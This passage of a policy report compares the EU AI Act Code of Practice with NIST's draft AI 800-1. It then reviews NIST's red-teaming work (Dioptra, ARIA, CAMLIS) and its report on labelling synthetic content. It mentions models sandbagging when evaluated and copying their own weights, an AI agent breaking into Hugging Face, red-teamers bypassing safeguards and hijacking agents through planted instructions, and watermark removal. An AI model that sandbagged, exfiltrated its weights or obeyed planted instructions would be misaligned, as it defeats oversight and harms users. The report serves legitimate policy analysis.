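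An earlier copy of the European Commission's page listed 28 signatories. Eight names have since disappeared and one has been added, none of them a leading AI developer, and the page gives no reason for the changes. Many of the remaining signatories probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies the chapter affects.

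The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had to wait another year to enforce them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had four main powers, which 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists by article:

- to demand documents and information (Article 91);
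- to evaluate a model and, if necessary, require access to it (Article 92);
- to order corrective measures (Article 93), which can include taking a model off the market;
- to impose fines (Article 101) of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Enforcement for models that were already on the market starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

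The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings, so receiving one does not mean a company has broken the rules.

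### The two texts side by side

The Code's safety chapter contains ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. The table compares them with the practices in the January 2025 draft of AI 800-1.

| Subject | US draft | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it | Voluntary to sign, but the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act are binding |
| Covered models | Dual-use foundation models, defined by size, breadth and dangerous capabilities (section 2) | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
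| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; child sexual abuse material; nonconsensual intimate images (sections 1 and 2) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation (Appendix 1.4); any others the company identifies (Measure 2.1) |
| Who sets acceptable risk | The company, through its "risk tolerances" (Practices 2.1 and 5.3) | The company, through written criteria that it must justify (Measures 1.1 and 4.1) |
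| Evaluation before release | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards (Practices 4.1 and 4.2) | A full risk assessment with "state-of-the-art" evaluations (Measures 1.2 and 3.2, Appendix 3) |
| Outside evaluators | Independence is one factor in choosing a red team (Practice 4.2); legal protection for researchers (Practice 6.4) | Required before release, with two exceptions (Appendix 3.5); free access for evaluators afterwards (Measure 3.5) |
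| Security of weights | In proportion to risk, "if necessary" (Practices 3.1 and 3.2) | Protection against at least non-state attackers and insiders (Measures 6.1 and 6.2, Appendix 4) |
| Incident reporting | Share verified reports with third parties; no deadline (Practice 7.3) | Initial report to the AI Office within two to 15 days (Measure 9.3) |
| Publication | Regular public reports (Practice 7.1) | Public summaries where necessary to assess or reduce risk (Measure 10.2); full reports to the AI Office (Measure 7.7) |
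| Open models | Consider a controlled release before publishing weights (Appendix B) | No general exemption, but the security duties end once the weights are public (Commitment 6) |

### Misuse, loss of control and manipulation

Under the US draft, a developer identifies who might use its model to cause harm. A signatory to the Code must also consider how the model might cause harm that nobody intends.

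"Loss of control" in the Code means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This risk also affects testing, because a model might detect that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperform. Signatories have to use techniques that minimise that possibility (Appendix 3.2). They also have to isolate models so that they cannot copy their own weights to outside computers (Appendix 4.4). By contrast, the US draft's advice on insider threats concerns people, such as employees and contractors. The 2023 order had named the evasion of human control as a danger, so the EU's text is closer to the order on this point than NIST's guidance is.

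"Harmful manipulation" means distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Some of it would be deliberate misuse, such as a government running a propaganda campaign through chatbots, but the US draft does not include it among its main examples.

The US draft gives more prominence to sexual abuse material and intimate images, which it treats as current harms that developers should manage. The Code lists them as examples to consider when looking for further risks (Appendix 1.1), not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code's entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also covers "attacks or accidents". The main text of the US draft excludes accidents, though its appendix on chemical and biological risk suggests that companies may consider unintentional harm by researchers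 with too little safety expertise.

Because the Code has a broader scope, companies must estimate the probability and severity of events such as loss of control, for which there is very little historical data. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. This is reasonable for severe and irreversible harms, but the companies' estimates will often be educated guesses.

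### Limits that the company sets for itself

Neither text gives a number for acceptable risk, but the Code requires signatories to commit in advance. For each of the four named risks, a signatory defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached (Measure 4.1). It also describes the protections each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far (Measure 1.1). Schuett and colleagues had proposed a similar approach for the US draft, but the AI Safety Institute adopted only part of it.

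The company sends this framework to the AI Office without redactions (Measure 1.4). It can still choose lenient tiers, but loosening them quietly after a bad test result would be harder because officials would have the earlier version and the company must explain each update in a changelog (Measure 1.3). Under the US draft, a company can raise its risk tolerance without telling anyone.

The Code is more specific about security. At a minimum, a company must plan for attacks by insiders and by an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one attack. The Code also lists protections, such as encrypting stored weights and reviewing who has access at least every six months, though companies can substitute others that achieve the same aims. These requirements are easier to check than the US advice to match security to the risk. But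 a company has to plan for attacks by foreign governments only if it expects them.

Under the EU Code, companies that publish their weights no longer need to protect them from theft. The security commitment also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The rest of the safety chapter still applies to open models, including a requirement that safeguards be sufficiently robust against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning (Measure 5.1). This requirement could be very hard to meet for an open model with seriously dangerous capabilities. The US draft is less demanding, suggesting little more than a controlled release before the weights are published.

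Officials in Brussels receive far more information under the Code than they would under the US draft, but the US draft calls for regular public reports. Signatories to the Code must publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information, so the public could receive less under the Code.

### One finding of biological uplift under both texts

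This example returns to the company whose model helps with laboratory work, and all its details are invented. In the company's small study, novices succeeded 10% of the time without the model and 24% with it. The company signed the Code, trained the model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and plans to release it in the United States and the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. It receives the study's results on 1 February.

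Under the US draft, the company should already have a profile of the novice attacker (Practice 1.2) and a plan in case its safeguards prove too weak (Practice 2.2). It would now add safeguards (5.1), ask a red team to attack them (4.2) and estimate the remaining risk (5.2). If it could not manage that risk adequately, it would decide whether to change or delay the release (5.3).

All of this should happen before release, but the draft sets no specific deadlines. Nobody outside the company has to see the study. The company might consult government experts about sensitive findings, and its public report would describe the testing, perhaps without the detailed threat scenario. If the company released the model despite the result, officials might not know about the result.

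Under the Code, the company must confirm its framework by 15 February, two weeks before release, and give it to the AI Office within five business days. If one of the framework's tiers is "the model at least doubles a novice's success rate", the model appears to have reached it, since the study's central estimate is 2.4 times. The company could argue that the sample was too small to be sure, but it has to include a safety margin for uncertainty and for the possibility that real attackers would get more out of the model than its testers did.

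The company can still release a model that reaches the tier, but only if it adds the protections that its framework lists for that tier, assesses the risk again, and judges the remaining risk acceptable (Measure 4.2).

Independent evaluators must also test the model before release. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. If the evaluators started on 1 February, they would finish on Friday 26 February, leaving the company a weekend to consider their findings. A company that had not already found an evaluator would probably have to postpone the release.

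By 1 March, the company must send the AI Office a report on the model (Measure 7.7), with redactions only where national security law requires them. The report includes:

- the results of the uplift study and any available reports from outside evaluators;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards;
- the company's reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

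If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive as late as 22 March, 15 business days after it was due. The company must still promptly send its reasons for going ahead with the release. Officials might therefore not see the full evidence until three weeks after the public gets the model. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval for release, so an official who found the reasoning weak would have to use the powers in the Act to question the company, test the model or order changes.

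If someone later dies in an incident involving the model, the Code requires the company to send an initial report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. Under the US draft, the company would share a verified report with an incident database or other developers whenever it chose.

### Similar methods without citations

The misuse-risk guidance and the EU Code of Practice share much of their method. Under both, developers describe how harm might occur, try to get the best performance out of a model during testing, attack their own safeguards, leave a margin for error and consider releasing a model in stages. Both also include protection for outside researchers who report flaws in good faith.

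The misuse-risk guidance and the Code both let a company save effort by comparing a new model with an older one, but the Code sets stricter conditions. It rules out the flawed comparison in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's example, where the older model had caused concern. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a company can use an older model as the "safe reference" only if the company knows enough about how that model works and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The weakness is that a model released before the Code was published can qualify without the full assessment.

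Neither document appears to draw on the other, at least openly. The Code's safety chapter does not mention NIST, though it refers to a RAND report on securing model weights and to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The main text of the US draft does not mention the EU Code, which was not yet final.

The Code's description of biological and chemical risk, which refers to "lowering the barriers to entry", is close to the wording of the 2023 order. The wording may have been borrowed, or it may just be common vocabulary in a small field. In practice the Code and the US guidance complement each other, since a company could use the guidance's appendix on designing uplift studies to carry out the evaluations that the Code requires.

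### Flexibility against duties that someone can check

One argument for the voluntary US approach is that little is known about how to measure these risks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged that cheap tests can exaggerate a danger and that few techniques exist for judging safeguards under real conditions. If officials made today's methods compulsory, companies might spend scarce expert time on poor tests. Voluntary guidance is also quicker to change. NIST published a much longer second draft less than six months after the first, while the Code's chairs suggested reviews about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases.

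That speed is valuable only if someone keeps revising the guidance, and NIST still listed the same second draft in March 2026. The Code is also less rigid than this argument implies. Signatories can use a different method if it works at least as well, and terms such as "state of the art" allow expectations to rise as the science improves. But this flexibility makes parts of the Code harder to enforce. An official can easily tell whether an incident report arrived within five days, but experts can disagree about whether a company's risk tiers are "appropriate".

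Supporters of binding duties can point out that a company under commercial pressure has a reason to interpret voluntary advice in its own favour. The survey behind *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also found expert support for outside checks. Between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before release would effectively reduce it, and 98% thought such audits technically feasible. These are opinions rather than measured results, and most of them predate any real experience with the Code.

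Checking compliance requires staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 just before enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's chairs had called for 100 people in the Office's AI safety unit. The Office also has help from a panel of 60 independent experts, and the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

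An incident in July 2026 raised doubts about how well the reporting duties worked. An AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Under Measure 9.3, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. Benifei's complaint suggests that officials were not getting timely information through the intended channel, though it does not establish that OpenAI missed a deadline.

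Enforcement also depends on political will. Researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers early, and one organiser told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. At the same time, Trump was threatening the EU over its fines on American technology companies.

For biological weapons and similar dangers, the EU approach is better, because when a company makes a decision that puts outsiders at risk, someone outside the company should see how it was reached. The US draft offers better practical advice on testing, which would be useful under either system. The Code may affect what companies do in the United States, since a developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape global expectations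 for frontier developers.

### What signatories have done differently

There is little public evidence that signing the Code changed what companies do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares leading companies' existing commitments and practices with the Code's third draft. It was published the day after the final Code appeared, so it provides a baseline for measuring later changes. It also shows that companies had already adopted some safety practices voluntarily, which makes it hard to credit the Code with any improvement.

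METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released a template for companies' safety frameworks (METR, 2025). The template is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, so it makes the Code easier to follow, but its release does not show that any signatory adopted it.

The most useful evidence is mostly confidential. Full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office, along with answers to the August requests about outside evaluations and monitoring. The requests to the other 30 or more companies provide limited evidence about compliance more generally. A year after the Act's duties took effect, those companies had still not published the training-data summaries it requires. The summaries are separate from the safety chapter, and the companies may not have signed the Code, but a binding duty did not get them to publish before anyone could enforce it.

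## Red-teaming guidelines and the tests NIST ran

Both the misuse-risk guidance and the EU Code call on developers to attack their own safeguards before releasing a model. The 2023 order had also directed NIST to explain how to run such tests, but NIST appears never to have issued a document devoted to that. It included some red-teaming advice in two other documents, released test software and supported two public exercises. The full report on one of those exercises remains unpublished.

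### Two items delivered, but not the guidelines

By the July 2024 deadline, NIST had produced something for both specific items in clause 4.1(a)(ii). For item (A), on managing dual-use foundation models, it had produced the first draft of AI 800-1, and for item (B), on testing environments, the Dioptra software. But none of the five products it released that day was a guide to red-teaming itself.

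Red-teaming guidelines still seemed to be on the way in February 2024, when Elham Tabassi of the AI Safety Institute spoke at a workshop in Pittsburgh. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the event, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), lists them among the tasks that the institute's consortium would help with.

Hoda Heidari, a professor at the university, explained to the workshop why developers needed them. Her group had studied public reports on six red-teaming exercises in the technology industry and found little in common between them. The attackers were variously subject experts, members of the public and other language models. Some companies tested once and others in several rounds. Many set very broad goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, which can encourage testers to concentrate on whatever is easiest to explore. Heidari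 proposed that guidelines should cover three stages:

- *Before the exercise:* which version of the model or system the team will test, what threat it will imitate, who belongs to the team and what would count as success.
- *During it:* how much time, computing power and access the team has, and what instructions and tools it receives.
- *Afterwards:* who can see and verify the findings, whether the exercise met its own criteria and how the developer will fix the problems.

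The Generative AI Profile gives advice on choosing red teams, and the second draft of AI 800-1 calls for certain records. Together, they cover much of this list. But AI 800-1 concerns only deliberate misuse, and the order defined red-teaming more broadly.

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy had pointed out that this definition was much wider than the usual one in computer security, where a red team imitates an attacker. They thought NIST's guidance might narrow it, and they wanted clearer legal protection for independent researchers who test models for problems other than security flaws. In its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, IAPS asked for outside testers to have enough access, independence, expertise and resources. The unfinished AI 800-1 partly addresses both requests.

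### Dioptra

Before the order, NIST had already started developing Dioptra, its free software for measuring how attacks affect a model. According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, open development began in 2022, and the software remained in early testing until NIST released version 1.0.0 on the order's deadline.

A user chooses a model, a data set, a type of attack and, optionally, a defence. Dioptra can measure three types of attack:

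- *Evasion* changes what the model receives, to make it give a wrong answer.
- *Poisoning* changes the training data.
- *Oracle* attacks probe a model to learn about its training data or parameters.

The software runs the experiment, keeps a record of every component so that someone else can repeat it, and reports the change in performance.

Suppose a city is considering a camera system that reads road signs, and the supplier claims 96% accuracy. The city's testers confirm this on 1,000 ordinary pictures. They then run an evasion attack on the same pictures, and accuracy falls to 61%. The supplier retrains the model with a defence, which raises accuracy under attack to 85% but lowers it on ordinary pictures to 94%. The city now knows that the defence recovers 24 of the 35 lost percentage points, at a cost of two points in normal use. (These figures are invented.)

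This works well because each picture has a correct answer. NIST originally built Dioptra for image classifiers of this kind, and SC Media mentions speech recognition as another possible use. A long chatbot answer about a dangerous subject is much harder to score, because someone with the right expertise has to judge how much it would help an attacker. Dioptra provides a testing environment, as item (B) required, but it is a modest response to a clause that focused especially on dual-use foundation models.

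NIST was still maintaining Dioptra in May 2026, when its *Dioptra* page on PyPI, a public repository for Python software, offered version 1.1.0 "with on-going improvements and development". NIST suggested using Dioptra to give a red team controlled access to a model, although full access controls were still "coming soon". An earlier version of NIST's *Dioptra* page described the software as tracking "AI risks". NIST has since changed that phrase to "potential benefits and negative consequences" without giving a reason, and it still listed the management of harmful bias among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

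### The ARIA pilot

Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is a NIST programme for testing how AI applications behave when people use them. According to Industrial Cyber's *NIST launches ARIA program to assess societal impacts, ensure trustworthy AI systems*, it was partly a response to a different clause of the order, on evaluating and auditing AI capabilities. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in November 2025, almost ten months after the revocation.

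NIST designed three harmless scenarios to stand in for more serious risks:

- In *TV Spoilers*, an application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. This represented the protection of private, proprietary or dangerous information.
- In *Meal Planner*, it had to respect dietary needs and preferences. This represented the risks of personalised AI, including harmful bias.
- In *Pathfinder*, it had to give accurate travel advice. This represented the risk of confident falsehoods.

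An application could break its rules by giving out prohibited information or by withholding information it was allowed to share, so a television chatbot that refused every question would also fail.

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In *model testing*, it used fixed prompts. One series began with a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, then added a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy and a preference for raw food. In *red teaming*, people tried to make the applications break their rules. In *field testing*, people used them for ordinary purposes and then completed a questionnaire. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects nobody had anticipated.

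Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, helped recruit the red team. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any US resident aged 18 or over could join, and that 457 people enrolled in the online event in September and October 2024. The paper mentions three language models rather than seven applications, so the public event may have covered only part of the pilot.

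Seven annotators then reviewed 508 conversations. NIST (2025) lists 964 individual judgements on whether an application had broken its rules: 185 were "yes", 445 were "no" and 334 gave no definite answer. In a smaller set of "calibrated" judgements, 49 were "yes" and 218 were "no", a violation rate of about 18%. These figures don't measure how often the applications fail in everyday use, because some of the conversations came from people trying to cause failures, and more than one annotator could judge the same conversation.

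NIST combined the evidence using what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls measurement trees. Answers to individual questions form the lowest branches, and each higher branch summarises those below it. The result is a score for the risk that an application will not work as intended, where 10 is the worst. NIST published three examples.

| Score | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
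|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

For Application A's red-teaming score, for example, the tree averages 3.52 from the annotators' judgements and 2.24 from the red-teamers' own answers to get 2.88. In all three examples, the overall score at the top of the tree equals the worst of the three levels' scores, so good results at two levels cannot offset a bad one at the third.

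Each application also did worst at a different level. The meal planner got its worst score on the fixed prompts, and red-teaming alone would have made it look much better. The television application did worst with ordinary users. These results support NIST's case for using several kinds of test, but only weakly, because NIST asked different questions at each level and the scores have no margins of error. NIST says it is working on measuring uncertainty. It also warns against comparing the three applications, since each did a different task.

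The pilot's main finding was that NIST could combine the three kinds of evidence. It did not show whether an application that withholds spoilers would also withhold instructions for making a weapon, since people seeking those instructions may be far more skilled and persistent than people seeking spoilers.

NIST has continued the programme since then. According to its publications list, on 18 September 2026 it published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* for people who want to run similar evaluations.

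### The exercise at CAMLIS

The best red-teamers from the ARIA pilot went on to test commercial products in person. Humane Intelligence invited the 30 highest scorers to this exercise, which it ran at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October 2024. About 40 AI researchers took part over two days, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation. The Decoder describes the event as part of ARIA, while Kennedy and colleagues mention only an "undisclosed U.S. government partner".

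The participants tested four systems that their owners had volunteered: Meta's open language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, a video avatar generator from Synthesia, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Working in two teams, they tried to make each system misbehave in ways that matched six risk categories, then judged how useful those categories were for red-teaming. The organisers took the categories from NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), so the exercise tested that document as well as the products.

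The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards in two days. They got some systems to reveal personal data, for example, and others to provide guidance for cyberattacks. The total doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded, how serious the typical weakness was or which product was safest. Judging those things would require the number of attempts and a breakdown by system.

Participants did not need specialist training. One, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that ordinary language was often enough to get past the safeguards. The participant also reported meeting staff from the White House science office, the government's cybersecurity agency and NIST at the event.

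The teams also found that NIST had defined some of its categories too vaguely to be useful in practice, according to The Decoder. The Decoder does not name those categories, but the profile's "Human-AI Configuration" category illustrates the problem. It includes emotional attachment to a chatbot, which usually develops over many conversations, so a red-teamer looking at a single friendly reply would have no clear basis for recording a violation. Kennedy and colleagues similarly consider popular lists of AI risks too general for most exercises unless someone adapts them to where and why people will use the system.

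In ARIA, NIST avoided this problem by telling testers exactly what counted as a failure in each scenario, but to do so it tested for spoilers instead of real harms. Proper red-teaming guidelines could have explained how to turn a broad category such as "Data Privacy" into an equally clear test, and the CAMLIS findings would have been good material for them.

### Why the report remains unpublished

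The participants' report was complete, but NIST never published it. According to The Decoder, several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, officials made that decision before Trump's January 2025 order to review work done under Biden.

A former NIST employee said it had been "very difficult" to publish such studies even under Biden, and compared this to the political suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

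The participant who wrote *Red Teaming 2* has confirmed part of this account independently of WIRED's anonymous sources. The participant wrote in a blog post, *unofficial publication*, that the report on the weaknesses the teams had found never came out. The post gives no reason beyond the date, January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

It is well established that the report went unpublished, but the political explanation comes from people WIRED did not name, and no written instruction to withhold the report has become public. The timing makes the explanation plausible. NIST later published the ARIA results, which is evidence against a general ban on red-teaming research but not against political caution in this case. ARIA dealt with recipes and television, whereas the CAMLIS report covered named companies' products and used a scheme that included misinformation and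 bias, both sensitive subjects for the new administration.

Some of the organisers and participants described the exercise in a paper that Kennedy and colleagues presented at a CAMLIS workshop in October 2025. Its authors include Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and Reva Schwartz, the first-named author of NIST's plan for the ARIA pilot. The paper explains how the organisers chose the testers and systems and what they asked the teams to do, but it does not list the 139 findings, so researchers cannot check the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) includes the CAMLIS exercise in a review of past exercises and classes it as team-based, with fewer than 100 red-teamers.

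### Later competitions and guidance

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for security vulnerabilities and other weaknesses, much as the CAMLIS teams had. NIST's list of CAISI news, which runs to at least April 2026, includes no such event, although another agency could have organised one.

CAISI helped analyse a public competition run by the company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against every model. More capable models were not always harder to hijack.

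NIST's newer documents on evaluation deal mostly with other methods. AI 800-3 explains how evaluators can use statistical models to draw sounder conclusions from test results, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as issued guidance, not a proposal. AI 800-4, also published, combines workshop findings with earlier research on the difficulties of monitoring deployed AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

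AI 800-2 comes closest to the practical instructions that the 2023 order called for, but it covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. It explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. CAISI released the first draft in January 2026. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI said it expected to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation, but did not say whether these would cover red-teaming.

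## The report on synthetic content

Section 4.5 of the 2023 order set out four steps towards having federal agencies label their own digital content, so that people could tell an official video from a fake. NIST completed the first in November 2024 with AI 100-4, a report on the available methods. Trump revoked the order two months later, before the White House budget office's step was due.

### Four steps towards labelled government content

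Under the order (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023), the deadlines for the second and third steps each depend on when the previous step finished. The last column below assumes that every step took the full time allowed.

| Clause | Step | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5(a) | The Commerce Department reports to the budget office and the national security adviser on existing and potential methods | 240 days after the order | 26 June 2024 |
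| 4.5(b) | The department develops guidance on existing tools for authenticating content and detecting synthetic content | 180 days after submitting the report | 23 December 2024 |
| 4.5(c) | The budget office tells agencies how to label and authenticate the content they produce or publish | 180 days after the guidance | 21 June 2025 |
| 4.5(d) | The council that writes federal purchasing rules considers amending them to reflect the guidance | None | None |

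None of these steps required AI companies to label anything. The purchasing council only had to "consider" new rules, so it could have decided against them.

NIST released a draft of AI 100-4 in April 2024, but the AI Safety Institute did not announce the final version until 20 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. The June deadline required the department to submit a report to the White House, not to publish one, so the department could have met it with an earlier version.

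### Provenance metadata

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) gives the technical detail behind the "information integrity" entry in the Generative AI Profile. One group of methods it describes records where content came from. Provenance metadata, for example, is attached to a file and can include who made it, when, with which tool, and how it was later edited.

A digital signature makes the metadata harder to fake. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file and its metadata, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the file or the metadata, the check fails. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a free specification that works this way for images, audio and video.

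A signature proves only that the signer endorsed the metadata, which may still be false. For example, a camera could sign a photograph that its AI software had already altered. Social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads, sometimes to protect users' privacy, and plain text loses it when someone copies the words into another document. The freelancers and eyewitnesses who supply many of newsrooms' pictures are also less likely to have signing tools.

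Partial adoption could do harm. In research that NIST cites, people who saw a notice that provenance information was incomplete or false trusted the content less than people who saw no provenance information, even when the content was honest.

### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo across a stock photograph, while others can be found only with software. A simple hidden watermark makes tiny changes to certain pixels, such as raising a brightness value from 200 to 201. Nobody would notice the change, but cropping or compressing the image can erase the watermark. Sturdier methods spread a pattern through the whole image or add it as the model generates the image.

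For text, one method sorts the possible next words into a "green" list and a "red" list each time the model is about to choose a word. The sorting depends on the preceding words, and the model favours the green list. If each list has an even chance of supplying any given word in ordinary writing, a 200-word passage would contain about 100 green words. The odds of 150 appearing by chance are less than one in a trillion. But about one in 50 ordinary 20-word passages would contain 15 or more green words, so short texts are much harder to judge. (These numbers are illustrative.)

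NIST reports that most current watermarks are vulnerable to removal. For texts of about 225 words, repeated paraphrasing by another model can cut the detection rate to 20%. In practical settings, paraphrasing had only a slight effect on texts longer than about 400 words. Attackers can remove many image watermarks by adding random noise and then using AI to clean up the picture.

Attackers can also forge watermarks. In one experiment, researchers used their own model to write text that detectors attributed to a different, watermarked model 80% of the time. Publishing everything needed to detect a watermark makes checking easy, but it also lets forgers adjust a fake until it passes. If the developer keeps the details secret, everyone has to rely on the developer to do the checking. Neither choice helps much with models that people run on their own computers, since they can usually turn the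 watermarking off.

### Detectors

Detectors look for traces that AI leaves in content, such as shadows that don't match the lighting, odd patterns of pixels or unusually predictable wording. They work without the creator's cooperation, so they are useful against people who avoid watermarks.

The main weakness of detectors is that they often work best on output from the generators used to train them. In two papers from 2022 and 2023 that NIST cites, image detectors were 50% to 70% accurate on output from other generators. Reported accuracy ranged from 62% to 99% for video, and from 50% to well above 90% for audio. Several studies found text detectors little better than chance on short passages. Text detectors also wrongly flagged English text more often when it was written by non-native speakers. All these figures predate the generators of 2026.

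Overall accuracy can also hide the harm that false alarms do. A university might check 1,000 students' essays, 100 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 90 of the 100 but also flags 5% of the other 900. It would then accuse 135 students, and 45 of them, a third, would be innocent. Some researchers therefore set a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.01%, and then measure how much AI content the detector still catches.

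### Abuse material and intimate images

NIST also reviewed ways to stop people from using AI to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

| Measure | How it works | Limit that NIST describes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developers remove abusive images before training | A model may combine separate, lawful concepts into an abusive image |
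| Filtering prompts | Software blocks requests for abusive content | Users can reword requests, and filters in open-source packages are easier to bypass |
| Filtering output | Software checks each image before the user receives it | Results depend on how well people labelled the software's training examples |
| Matching known images | Platforms share digital fingerprints of confirmed images and block matches | Exact fingerprints miss altered copies, while looser ones can produce false matches |
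| Tracking provenance | Watermarks or metadata identify an image as AI-generated | Victims suffer harm anyway, and offenders could mark real abuse images as AI-generated |
| Red-teaming | Testers check whether a system will produce such images | Testers could break the law, because US companies have no immunity for producing abuse material in tests |

The developers of LAION-5B, a widely used set of images and captions, tried to remove sexually explicit and harmful material, but researchers still found child abuse images in it. Intimate images of adults are also difficult to screen, because software can't determine from a picture whether the person consented.

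As printed, the report says that sharing fingerprints "will prevent all harms" from these images, but the rest of the sentence makes clear that NIST left out a "not".

### No single method is enough

NIST concludes that none of the techniques is a complete solution and that the value of each depends on how people use it. Some work better together. For example, a publisher could attach signed metadata to a picture and also embed a watermark that is likely to survive if a platform removes the metadata. NIST adds that technical methods need support from education and other social measures, and that most of the approaches could be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

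This conclusion is well supported, but AI 100-4 surveys the methods without ranking them or recommending a combination for any particular user. A government press officer with a video to publish would learn a good deal from it about signatures and watermarks, but not which to use. The guidance and agency instructions in the next two steps could have answered that question.

### Where the sequence stopped

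When Trump revoked the order, only the first step, the report, was clearly complete. If the department had submitted it by the June 2024 deadline, the guidance due within 180 days was already four weeks late. If the 180 days ran from the report's publication in November, the guidance was not due until 19 May 2025.

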